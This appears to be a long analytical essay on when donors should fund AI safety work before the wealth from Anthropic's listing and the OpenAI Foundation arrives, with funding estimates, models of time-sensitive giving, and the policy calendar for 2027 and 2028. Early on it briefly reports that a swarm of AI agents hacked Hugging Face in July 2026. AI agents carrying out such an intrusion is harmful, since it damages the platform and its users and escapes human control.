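# Time-sensitive AI safety funding: what early donors can do before new AI wealth arrives

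## What new money is expected, and when can it be spent?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident, or a system pursuing aims its developers never intended. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make them reliably follow human intentions, and build tools to monitor them. Others work on law and policy, such as by drafting rules for AI companies and supplying governments with people who understand the technology. AI companies do much of the technical work themselves, but much of the rest falls to nonprofits that depend on donations. For example, Redwood Research was one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyze the breach when a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40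 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood had received $36 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

A handful of funders pay for most of this nonprofit work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest, and is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its published AI safety grants came to about $400 million in 2025. Its 2026 total may reach $1 billion, about half of what it is on track to give across all causes. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to the field in 2025 and could direct $350 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $35 million and plans to give a similar amount. Manifund, an online platform where individual grantmakers can approve projects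 within days, distributes about $6 million a year. Private individuals also give, directly or through pooled funds. The main funders together gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and may give roughly $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals count some dollars twice, since funders often give through one another.

Much more money for AI safety may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and its founders and employees have promised a large part of their stock to charity. A foundation with a big stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also begun to give. These founders, employees, company funds and foundations, whose shares are only now becoming saleable, are the later donors. An early donor is anyone who can give to AI safety before most of that new wealth can be spent. Whether early donors should act differently because later donors are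 coming depends first on how much money will arrive and when.

### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, as Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The stock opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $87.64 on November 23. Nearly all the charitable promises consist of stock, so their dollar value depends on the share price. The news site TechCrunch put the commitments at $156 billion, assuming about $95 a share and leaving out the co-founders. At the offering price, the same shares are worth roughly $136 billion.

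The largest part of that total is the new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million shares. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund and lets the board add a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The baseline is reportedly the $83 offering price, which would put the first increase near $124.50 a share. Anthropic has not announced when the fund will start paying out. The company's longest example of how the fund could be used is help for workers displaced by AI.

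Employees are the second channel. About half of the staff pledge shares through a program in which the company adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee pledges and one for each share newer staff pledge. TechCrunch estimated the pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion, again at $95 a share. That ratio suggests that around two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher match. The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports a large non-cash charge for charitable giving in the accounts Anthropic showed prospective investors, so the company already counts these gifts as an expense.

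Anthropic's seven co-founders have made the largest but least certain promise, to give away 80% of their personal equity. The pledged shares are worth $112 billion at the offering price. Canelakes notes that Anthropic describes the pledges in its listing documents as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, and the co-founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Founders often keep shares to keep control, but that reason is weaker here than usual. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a separate company owned by the co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote and no economic rights, so they can give away ordinary shares without giving up that vote.

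The table values each channel at the $83 offering price, scaling down TechCrunch's estimates for the employee pledges and the match.

| Channel | Value at $83 a share | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | about $70 billion | No payout timetable yet |
| Employees' pledged shares | about $20 billion | For most, within 180 days of the listing |
| Company match on those pledges | about $46 billion | Depends on the employee gifts |
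| Co-founders' 80% pledge | $112 billion | Within 365 days, with a portion at around 180 days |

The last column reflects the lock-up, the period after a listing when insiders may not sell or give away most of their shares. For most holders, it ends around mid-May 2027, but it could end sooner, once Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. For the co-founders, it ends in November 2027, or somewhat earlier if the third-quarter results come out first.

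None of these values is stable. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the same 80% pledge at $37.8 billion, because investors then valued the company at $380 billion. The pledge's value has roughly tripled since. It could also fall, and the end of the lock-up may contribute. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that the billions of shares still waiting for release could push down the share price over the coming year.

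### The OpenAI Foundation

Most of OpenAI's charitable wealth is in the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company. In a public conversation in July 2026, published by Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, put the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion, about half of it on the OpenAI side. That implies the foundation holds roughly $200 billion, an amount that rises and falls with OpenAI's valuation.

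The foundation has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, without waiting for OpenAI to list its shares. Perhaps $250 million of that will go to what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as the safety of AI models. A listing would make it much easier to turn a stake of this size into cash, but the planned date keeps changing. In September, OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). By December 1, it planned to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was then trying to raise up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

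### The forms a gift can take

US law treats gifts differently depending on what the recipient does with the money. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the organization can do only limited lobbying and cannot back candidates for office. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit in support of its mission, but its donors get no deduction. A hard-dollar contribution goes straight to a candidate's campaign, and federal law caps how much each person may give to a federal candidate. As of March 2026, Transformer had counted $401,250 in such contributions from Anthropic employees to four politicians' campaigns.

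Anthropic keeps its political giving separate from its charitable giving. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates for AI safeguards, but it has ruled out using the equity in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political giving. The fund is a wholly owned limited liability company. Anthropic chose this form over a 501(c)(3) so that it could switch between kinds of giving, and as a result the fund has no legal obligation to pay out a minimum each year.

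Many employees will probably use a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor puts in shares, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants from the account later, with no deadline. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University who debated Berger in the Asterisk conversation, called these funds "a scandal" because the donor gets the whole tax benefit upfront while the sponsor earns fees for as long as the money stays in the account. Berger was less troubled, saying that donor-advised funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average, compared with the 5% typical of private foundations, which have a legal minimum. Reich accepted an aggregate rate of roughly 15 to 20% but pointed out that the industry does not publish figures for individual funds, so a few that give quickly may raise the average while many others give very little.

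Someone who gives appreciated shares to charity gets the tax deduction and also avoids capital gains tax on the shares. According to Reich, wealth advisers are already marketing donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff. Once shares are in such a fund, the money can never go to a candidate's campaign, so a donor who wants to support political work on AI safety has to keep some money out of the fund.

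### From a listing to a grant

The promised charitable money has not yet arrived, despite the news that Anthropic has gone public. Four separate events must happen before it can pay a researcher's salary, and so far only the first has happened.

The first event, the listing on November 19, gave the shares a public price but left most of them locked up. The second is the end of the lock-up. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their stock until spring 2027. The third is the transfer of shares to a charity or a charitable account, which donors may time to suit their taxes or put off because they are busy. The fourth is a grant to a working organization, and the money can't pay for staff or an office until then.

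The gap between the third event and the fourth can be long. Canelakes reported that in November 2026 Anthropic promised Bay Area charities $50 million by the end of 2027, through a donor-advised fund run by the San Francisco Foundation. The initial grants, to a food bank and three other local causes, came to $500,000, or 1% of the pledge. The program still had a year to run, so that percentage is only weak evidence of its pace. But average payout rates also suggest a long gap. If an employee moves shares into a donor-advised fund in June 2027 and pays out 20% of the balance each year, about half of the original gift will remain in mid-2030, before counting any investment growth.

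Some people expect this group to be faster. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, told the Associated Press that people in AI "are giving now". Nash has an interest in thinking so, but the claim is plausible because some of the money has been available for months. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Actual sales may have been much lower, since buyers were reportedly struggling to find employees willing to sell. Even so, a sale on this scale could have produced more money than the whole AI safety field receives in a year. Some Anthropic employees could therefore be early donors themselves.

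Based on these dates, the first large wave of employee gifts could come out of lock-up in the second quarter of 2027 and reach organizations from the second half of that year. Most of the co-founders' money is unlikely to reach them before 2028.

### How much a year

The best-known estimate of the yearly flow comes from Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In a May 2026 blog post, Ransohoff estimated that the leading AI companies would generate about $370 billion in philanthropic assets and at least $37 billion a year in giving. The annual figure is a tenth of the assets, and it depends mostly on that assumed spending rate. Berger started from $400 billion, called 10% a year "not a crazy assumption", and arrived at around $40 billion. As Berger told Smith, that equals the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations, though it is less than a tenth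 of all US charitable giving. Berger also stressed that the range of possible outcomes is far wider than a single figure suggests, especially in the early years.

Reich doubts the 10% rate, saying that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich gave away only 1 or 1.5% a year, despite very public campaigns to make them give more. At that rate, $400 billion would yield $4 to $6 billion a year, compared with $20 billion at the 5% typical of private foundations. The historical rate is probably too low for the new money, because it describes people giving from private fortunes, while the OpenAI Foundation's half of the total already belongs to a nonprofit. Reich also conceded that donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a strong reason to spend quickly. But 10% looks too high for 2027, when the co-founders' shares will be locked up for much of the year and the Public Benefit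 Fund may not have begun to pay. Both estimates predate that fund, which adds about $70 billion to the assets but nothing yet to the annual flow.

No one knows how much of this will go to AI safety, because the same donors also care about global health, animal welfare and other causes. If the share is 5%, AI safety would receive $2 billion a year at the $40 billion level. That is slightly more than the field's likely total for 2026, so its funding would roughly double. At $6 billion a year, the same share would be $300 million, less than Longview alone may direct in 2026.

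Coefficient Giving is already spending faster, even before the lock-up ends, and Berger said the expected new money is part of the reason.

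## What makes a funding opportunity lose value if it is delayed?

Giving sooner makes sense only if a dollar does more good now than the larger sum it could grow into would do later. Hoffman gives the simplest case in *GiveWell*, an essay about the charity evaluator. At a 6% return, a dollar set aside this year becomes $1.06 next year and $1.79 in ten years, so a donor does more good by waiting if an equally good opportunity will still be there. But the same reasoning applies every year, so the donor would never give. Anyone who does give must expect some opportunities to get worse, and has to work out which ones get worse faster than money grows.

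### The break-even return

Let v(t) be the good that a dollar does if a donor spends it at time t, and let r be the yearly return on money the donor keeps. After T years each dollar has become (1 + r)^T dollars, and each of those does v(T) of good. Waiting loses if

v(T) × (1 + r)^T < v(0)

An opportunity is time-sensitive when a donor's investment returns would not make up for the value lost by waiting. Suppose the good a dollar does falls from 100 units to 60 in a year. A donor who waits then needs $1.67 to do the good that $1 does today, so waiting is better only if the donor's investments return more than 67%. If the same fall takes two years, the required return is about 29% a year. Few investments return 67% in a year, but Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between March and November 2026, so someone who held its shares over that period would have earned well over 67%.

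The value v(T) should be that of the best use of money the donor will know about at time T, which may not be today's favorite project. Suppose the donor has a one-in-four chance of finding something else worth 100 per dollar within a year. The expected value of a dollar next year is then 70 instead of 60, and the break-even return drops from 67% to 43%.

### Deadlines and lead times

The simplest reason is a deadline. A contribution to a candidate is worth nothing to the campaign once the election is over, and no investment return can make up for that. Before the deadline, though, waiting may do no harm. If a campaign needs to pay for advertisements in October, a contribution in September can be as useful as one in March. Many deadlines are also uncertain. If there is a 20% chance that a legislature will settle a question within the year, waiting until the end of the year reduces the expected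 value of a dollar spent on influencing it by 20%, and the donor would need a 25% investment return to break even.

Most projects also have a lead time, L, between when a donor pays for them and when they become useful, and more money cannot eliminate it. Let H be the horizon, the date after which the work no longer matters, perhaps because governments and companies will by then have made the decisions it was meant to inform. A project that a donor pays for at time t is useful for H − t − L years. The table shows the loss from a one-year delay when the lead time is two years.

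| Horizon | Useful years if funded now | Useful years if funded in a year | Value lost | Break-even return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 | 0 | All of it | No return is enough |
| 5 years | 3 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 years | 8 | 7 | 12.5% | 14% |
| 25 years | 23 | 22 | 4% | 5% |

A project that seems urgent to a donor who expects decisive events within three years can seem routine to one who expects them in twenty-five. People sometimes disagree about whether a grant is urgent because they disagree about how soon AI will transform the world.

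Output usually builds up more gradually than this. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* describes a calculator that counts each of a new researcher's first two years as 0.30 of a quality-adjusted year, each of the next two as 0.70, and each later year as 0.80. Over a five-year horizon, someone who starts now produces 2.8 quality-adjusted years, and someone who starts a year later produces 2.0. The delay reduces output by 29%, slightly less than the one-third loss in the table. Over a three-year horizon, it reduces output by 54%, compared with a total loss in the table. In both cases the late starter still has to go through the slow early years, so the year lost is the last and most productive one.

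### Growth that money cannot hurry

Some assets build up only over time, however much anyone spends. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, called this "time compression diseconomies". In corporate research, for example, spending at a steady rate over a given period produces more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half as long. They also argue that a company cannot buy its customers' trust and has to earn it through a history of honest dealing. Something similar is probably true of a policy group's standing with legislators.

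Dierickx and Cool add that this is not true of many assets. A donor could probably commission an opinion survey just as easily in 2028 as today.

How much is lost by starting late depends on the growth rate. If an organization doubles in size every year, one that starts a year late is half as big at every date, and a donor would need a 100% return to make up for the delay. More generally, the break-even return equals the growth rate. Doubling every year is fast, though. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* cites figures from MATS, a large training program for AI safety researchers, that show applications growing 80% a year but the supply of working researchers growing only 25%. At that slower rate, starting a year late leaves the supply 20% smaller, and the break-even return is 25%.

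An organization that starts late catches up in size once growth hits a ceiling, so the delay matters less over longer periods. For example, an organization that starts with 10 staff and doubles each year until it reaches 80 provides 150 staff-years of work over the first four years. If it starts a year late, it provides only 70 by the same date, a loss of 53%. Over ten years the totals are 630 and 550, a loss of 13%. In both cases the late organization is permanently behind by 80 staff-years, or one year of work at full size.

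### Early choices that shape later ones

A funding opportunity can also lose value because other people make choices in the meantime that are hard to undo. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) describes a process as path-dependent when each step in one direction makes further steps in that direction more likely, because switching becomes harder. Its example is an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats until the urn is full. The early draws largely determine the final mix.

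Suppose a donor who prefers red can add one extra red ball at any point. Adding it at the start raises the expected final share of red by about 17 percentage points, from 50% to 67%. Adding it after ten draws raises the share by about 4 points on average, and after 98 draws by half a point. How much the donor loses by waiting therefore depends on how many draws happen in the meantime. A year's delay may matter a lot in a field where officials and new organizations make choices every month, and very little where nobody is making decisions.

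According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, more than half of the world's railway routes use a track width of four feet eight and a half inches because the engineer George Stephenson had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle. Most engineers have since preferred wider track. Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this kind of persistence, partly because formal institutions resist change.

The main objection is that people can see a bad start coming and fix it. Puffert attributes this argument to the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who pointed out that the owner of a better product can sell it below cost at first to win users. A donor with billions of dollars could do much the same for a better idea that came second, but the price rises with time. Puffert also describes a simple model by the economist W. Brian Arthur in which each user prefers one of two technologies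 by 2 points, and every ten adopters make a technology worth 1 point more to the next user. Once one technology leads by more than twenty adopters, even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it. A late sponsor of the rival can still pay them to switch, but the payment needed grows by a point for every ten adopters added to the lead.

Puffert's reply to Liebowitz and Margolis is that people often cannot tell which path is better until it is too late. That supports acting early, but it should also worry early donors, who may lock in the wrong choice themselves. Page (2006) complained in *Path Dependence* that the term "path dependence" had come to cover almost any process in which someone can find or claim increasing returns. A group that says it must be first should be able to explain why a better-funded group could not displace it two years later.

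### What waiting can teach

The best-known case for doing some work later is the philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). It is about people's work rather than donations, but most of the reasoning applies to donations too. Ord describes people as "nearsighted with respect to time", meaning that a threat is harder to make out the further away it is. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may then learn that another approach mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more later, when people know better where to direct it.

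Ord also gave several reasons to act early. Changes of course and lasting improvements in skill or organization are worth more the sooner they happen. Early work can also attract more people and money. Finally, some research has stages that must be done in sequence, though Ord was least sure about this last reason because the business examples suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. Ord concluded that narrow research done in 2014 might plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, whereas work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much.

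These figures were based on long AI timelines. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the most prominent researchers said 2050. A donor who expects the decisive period within five years has much less time to benefit from waiting. Researchers can also now test their ideas on powerful AI systems that did not exist in 2014. Ord's distinction between narrow and flexible work is still useful, though. Trained people and political influence keep much of their value when plans change, while a bet on a single technical approach may lose all of it. Ord also lists money as a flexible resource, which is one reason for donors to hold on to theirs.

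### Dilution

Even when a project has no deadline of its own, giving early can be better because of dilution, the fall in what one more dollar achieves when many other dollars arrive in the same period. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025) gives the example of a donor who has $200,000 for a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. If the donor gives $100,000 this year, the other $100,000 would increase the charity's funding by 9% if also given this year, but by only 1% if given next year.

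Suppose each doubling of the charity's budget in a given year does the same amount of good, a common way to model diminishing returns. The second $100,000 would then have to grow to about $909,000 by next year to do as much good as it would now. If returns diminish more slowly, with the good done proportional to the square root of the budget, it would have to grow to about $300,000. Ordinary investment returns fall far short of both figures.

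A tenfold increase may be realistic for a single charity that new donors like, but it is high for AI safety as a whole. If new donors add $2 billion a year to the field's roughly $1.8 billion, the value of an extra dollar would roughly halve under the first assumption, and the break-even return would be a little over 100%. If they add only $300 million, the break-even return would be about 17%. Existing funders can further narrow the gap between the value of a dollar now and later by spending sooner, as Coefficient Giving is already doing.

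Kaufman said the prediction could fail if Anthropic collapsed, its listing took years, or its employees preferred to fund other things. The listing came about seven months before the median date on the prediction market he cited, and at several times the valuation he used. What the employees will fund is still unknown. Kaufman also regretted not giving more to the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving began to fund it.

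The argument for giving before other donors arrive predates Anthropic. GiveWell's *Front-loading my personal giving this year* (2016) describes its author's plan to give two years' worth of donations at once and skip the following year. His original reason was a likely change in tax law, but he also thought more donors might arrive and take the best remaining opportunities. He would have given three years' worth if his personal circumstances had been different, but he did not want to plan further ahead than that because too much could change.

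Dilution applies to anything that later donors will also support, whether a food bank or an AI policy institute. It lowers v(T) too, so if enough new money arrives, almost every project will satisfy the inequality above. To find out whether a project is urgent for reasons other than dilution, a donor should estimate v(T) as if total funding would stay the same. Dilution is still a good reason to give early, but it does not help a donor choose between two projects that the same later donors would support.

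### When someone else would pay later

If a later donor would fund the same project anyway, the early gift has only speed-up value, the good done by making the project happen sooner. Let p be the chance that someone else would fund the project at time T. The early gift then achieves v(0) − p × v(T) per dollar. With the earlier figures of 100 now and 60 in a year, the gift achieves 100 if nobody else would fund the project, 70 if there is an even chance that someone would, and 40 if a later donor is certain. If the project loses no value from delay and a later donor is certain, the early gift does no direct good. It frees the later donor's money for something else, but that may not be worth much in a year when money is plentiful.

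A malaria vaccine grant shows how to check such a claim afterwards. In January 2022 GiveWell recommended $5 million for PATH, a global health nonprofit, to bring forward the rollout of the RTS,S vaccine in parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. Gavi, an alliance that helps countries pay for vaccines, was expected to start supporting the same rollout in January 2024. According to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), vaccination began in Malawi in November 2022, in Ghana in February 2023 and in Kenya in March 2023, ten to fourteen months before Gavi's support was expected. Three-dose coverage among eligible children was 69% in 2023, according to government data, compared with the roughly 50% GiveWell had predicted.

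GiveWell counted only the difference between the vaccination coverage the grant produced and the coverage it expected without the grant. Even on that stricter basis, it judged that the grant was plausibly around its usual bar for cost-effectiveness. The estimate is uncertain, since governments' vaccination figures can be inflated and World Health Organization staff said the rollout might have started in late 2023 without the grant. But it shows that making something happen a year sooner can be worth paying for, even when another funder is already expected.

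### Testing a claim of urgency

Donors can put five questions to anyone who says that a project cannot wait.

1. What is the calendar-bound step? The applicant should be able to name something that more money later could not speed up, such as an election date, a two-year training period or the time it takes to earn a regulator's trust. Money in hand does not always remove the obstacle either. A general election delayed the vaccine work in Kenya even though PATH already had the grant, and GiveWell concluded that it should have planned around it.

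2. Who would fund it later? The donor needs a rough probability and a date, because a project that would otherwise never happen deserves far more credit than one that would happen a year later. The best person to ask is often the likely later funder, as GiveWell did with Gavi both before and after the vaccine grant.

3. What would a year's delay cost? Even a rough percentage lets a donor compare giving now with investing. A 10% loss means that waiting pays if the return is above 11%. A loss of half requires a return of more than 100%. The estimate should leave out dilution, which would otherwise make every project look urgent.

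4. Can the window reopen? A training program that misses one intake can usually run the next, and a legislature that drops a bill may return to it in another session. In those cases the donor loses the time until the next opening rather than the whole opportunity. Some losses are permanent, however. Vaccinating a child in 2024 does not prevent the malaria that child caught in 2023.

5. Who gains from calling it urgent? Organizations that need money have an obvious interest in saying so. Kaufman was running the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a nonprofit project to detect new pathogens, when he made the case for giving early. Other people gain from delay, including the fee-earning sponsors of donor-advised funds. Neither interest makes an argument wrong, but a donor should look for evidence from people who will not receive the money. GiveWell checked the one-year estimate with Gavi and the World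 Health Organization instead of relying on PATH alone. It did not speak to anyone in the three countries, either before the grant or in the review, and says it should have.

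## Which policy and political opportunities will close first?

Legislatures and election officials publish their dates in advance, so claims of urgency are easier to check in politics than in most other fields. But a date alone does not make a law possible. The political scientist John Kingdon spent four years interviewing people who worked on US health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that a new policy needs three things at once: officials who see a problem, a workable proposal, and favorable politics, such as a new administration or a shift in public mood. A policy window is the period when all three are present. It closes when officials think they have dealt with the problem, when their attention moves elsewhere, when sympathetic people leave office, or when nobody has a proposal ready.

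Policy windows can open on schedule, after an election or when a law comes up for renewal, or because of an unplanned event. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, but opponents had badly weakened it by the summer of 1962. That July, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects abroad, had come close to reaching the US market. President Kennedy signed a strengthened bill in October. It required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The scandal was about safety, but Kefauver had wanted that rule for years and had a text ready.

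By September 2026, members of both parties were floating AI proposals after several high-profile cyber incidents (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). By then, a donor who had decided to found a policy group after the Hugging Face breach in July would still have been recruiting a director.

Suppose a policy group needs two years to become useful, the donor cares about the next five, and each year has a 30% chance of an event that opens a policy window. A group that starts now has a 66% chance of being ready for at least one such event. If it starts a year later, the chance is 51%. The delay loses 22% of the value, so waiting would be worthwhile only if the donor's investments returned more than 29% over that year. This loss is substantial, but much smaller than the total loss from missing an election.

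Kingdon's account explains past laws better than it predicts new ones. An applicant who says a policy window is open should be able to name the bill, the committee and the date.

### The calendar for 2027 and 2028

The table sets the main political dates against the release of Anthropic shares.

| Date | Political event | State of the new money |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | House Democrats prepare an AI framework | Mostly locked up |
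| January 3, 2027 | The current Congress ends and a Democratic one begins | Mostly locked up |
| January to June 2027 | Most state legislatures do their year's work | Employee shares come out of lock-up around mid-May |
| First half of 2027 | Presidential candidates start to declare | Few employee gifts have reached organizations |
| September 2027 | California's legislature finishes for the year | First large employee gifts arriving |
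| December 2, 2027 | First group of EU high-risk duties begins | Co-founders' lock-up has just ended |
| Around December 2027 | Candidates file for the earliest congressional primaries | Employee gifts available |
| August 2, 2028 | Second group of EU high-risk duties begins | Co-founders' gifts may be arriving |
| November 7, 2028 | Presidential and congressional elections | All the pledged employee and co-founder shares can move |

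The chance to shape the new Congress's first AI bills will close first, followed by the spring state sessions. Both are already too close for a new organization to make much difference. A gift in December 2026 could pay for an existing group to hire a lobbyist in Austin or Sacramento, but a group founded that month would spend the session hiring. The 2028 general election is the least urgent, since later donors will have had a year or more to prepare for it.

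### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November and will replace a Republican Congress that mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it. They plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that the proposals would require independent testing of advanced systems, strengthen consumer protections and address companies' liability. Senate Democrats are still debating how to move quickly, and one senator has proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

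Some drafting is happening before the new members arrive. Representative Ted Lieu said a House Democratic commission would have a framework ready for the party's leader, Hakeem Jeffries, by the end of 2026, the Miami Herald reported. Outside experts can probably change a bill most easily at this stage, before party leaders have committed to a text.

Passing a strong law will be much harder. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any bill must survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Donald Trump's term runs until January 2029. Londoño welcomes this as a chance for modest rules, but donors who want strict ones may have their best opportunity in 2029, when later donors will be able to help. Until then,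 early donors can fund groups that improve drafts, supply witnesses for hearings and seek the Republican support needed to override a veto.

### The fight over state laws

Congress could also pass a law that closes other windows. Preemption means using federal law to override state law, and its supporters have tried to apply it to AI repeatedly:

- In mid-2025, congressional Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.
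- By November 17, 2025, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defense bill, as Alvarez reported in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). That failed too.
- In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws.
- In March 2026, Trump proposed a national framework that would override them. It met a cool reception from Democratic leaders, according to Whitford (2026), in *Chilly reception from Democrats signals challenges for Trump's US AI framework*.
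- In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. It would also make the leading AI companies open up their models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The June draft had three sponsors from each party, Roll Call (2026) reported. But the House Republican leader, Steve Scalise, who supports preemption, said he would look to a committee chairman rather than Obernolte for AI legislation. Bills not passed by January 3 lapse, so the final weeks of 2026 are the last chance to pass preemption under a Republican majority.

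Congress will be less likely to override state AI laws if Democrats control it, but it still could. Democrats want testing requirements, and the president, who wants to override the states, could demand that in exchange for not vetoing them. If Congress enacted a three-year freeze in mid-2027, states could not pass rules on AI development until mid-2030. For someone who expects the decisive period to fall within five years, that would rule out new state rules for most of the time they could help.

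Opponents of preemption have to defeat every attempt, because its supporters need to win only once. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Such work needs steady funding for several years, since even a large sum that arrives in 2028 cannot pay for a response to a bill in 2027.

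### State sessions and the 2028 campaign

All fifty state legislatures hold regular sessions in 2027, and most will finish by the end of June. Donors who miss a session will usually have to wait a year for the next chance. California's two-year session lets lawmakers carry unfinished bills into 2028. The wait is longer in Texas, where the legislature meets from January 12 to May 31 and then not again until January 2029, unless the governor calls a special session.

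Presidential candidates typically declare in the first half of the year before the election and begin choosing advisers and positions then. In *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026), Curi writes that AI is turning from a niche debate into a wedge issue, and that half-formed views on it are no longer enough for candidates. Early donors have more reason to fund people who brief the campaigns in spring 2027 than advertisements in October 2028, when much more money will be available for advertising.

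Congressional races fall in between. Candidates in states with early primaries, such as Texas, must file around December 2027, but they decide whether to run months earlier. Employee money may arrive in time to support those candidates, but probably too late to persuade many people to run.

### What the midterm money bought

The 2026 midterms were the first elections in which AI money played a large part. Most of it went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), which used a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

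Leading the Future, one of the two main networks, wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, includes Public First Action, the pro-safeguards nonprofit that Anthropic funds.

Anthropic does not allow its gifts to Public First Action to be used to influence federal elections, so the money for that had to come from other donors. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Earlier in the campaign, Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that super PACs in Public First Action's network had received at least $5.5 million from donors the group did not name. Transformer called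 this ironic for a group that campaigns for transparency. The largest named individual donor at that point was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000.

The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, was running in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th District. By Sataua's later count, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan noted in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), so Leading the Future's victory may not have gained it a friendlier member of Congress.

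The table shows how some of the networks' other candidates fared in November. It combines Sataua's figures with those in White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Some of the spending was in primaries.

| Race | Candidate favored | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future, with a pro-data-center group | $4.8 million | Lost |
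| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
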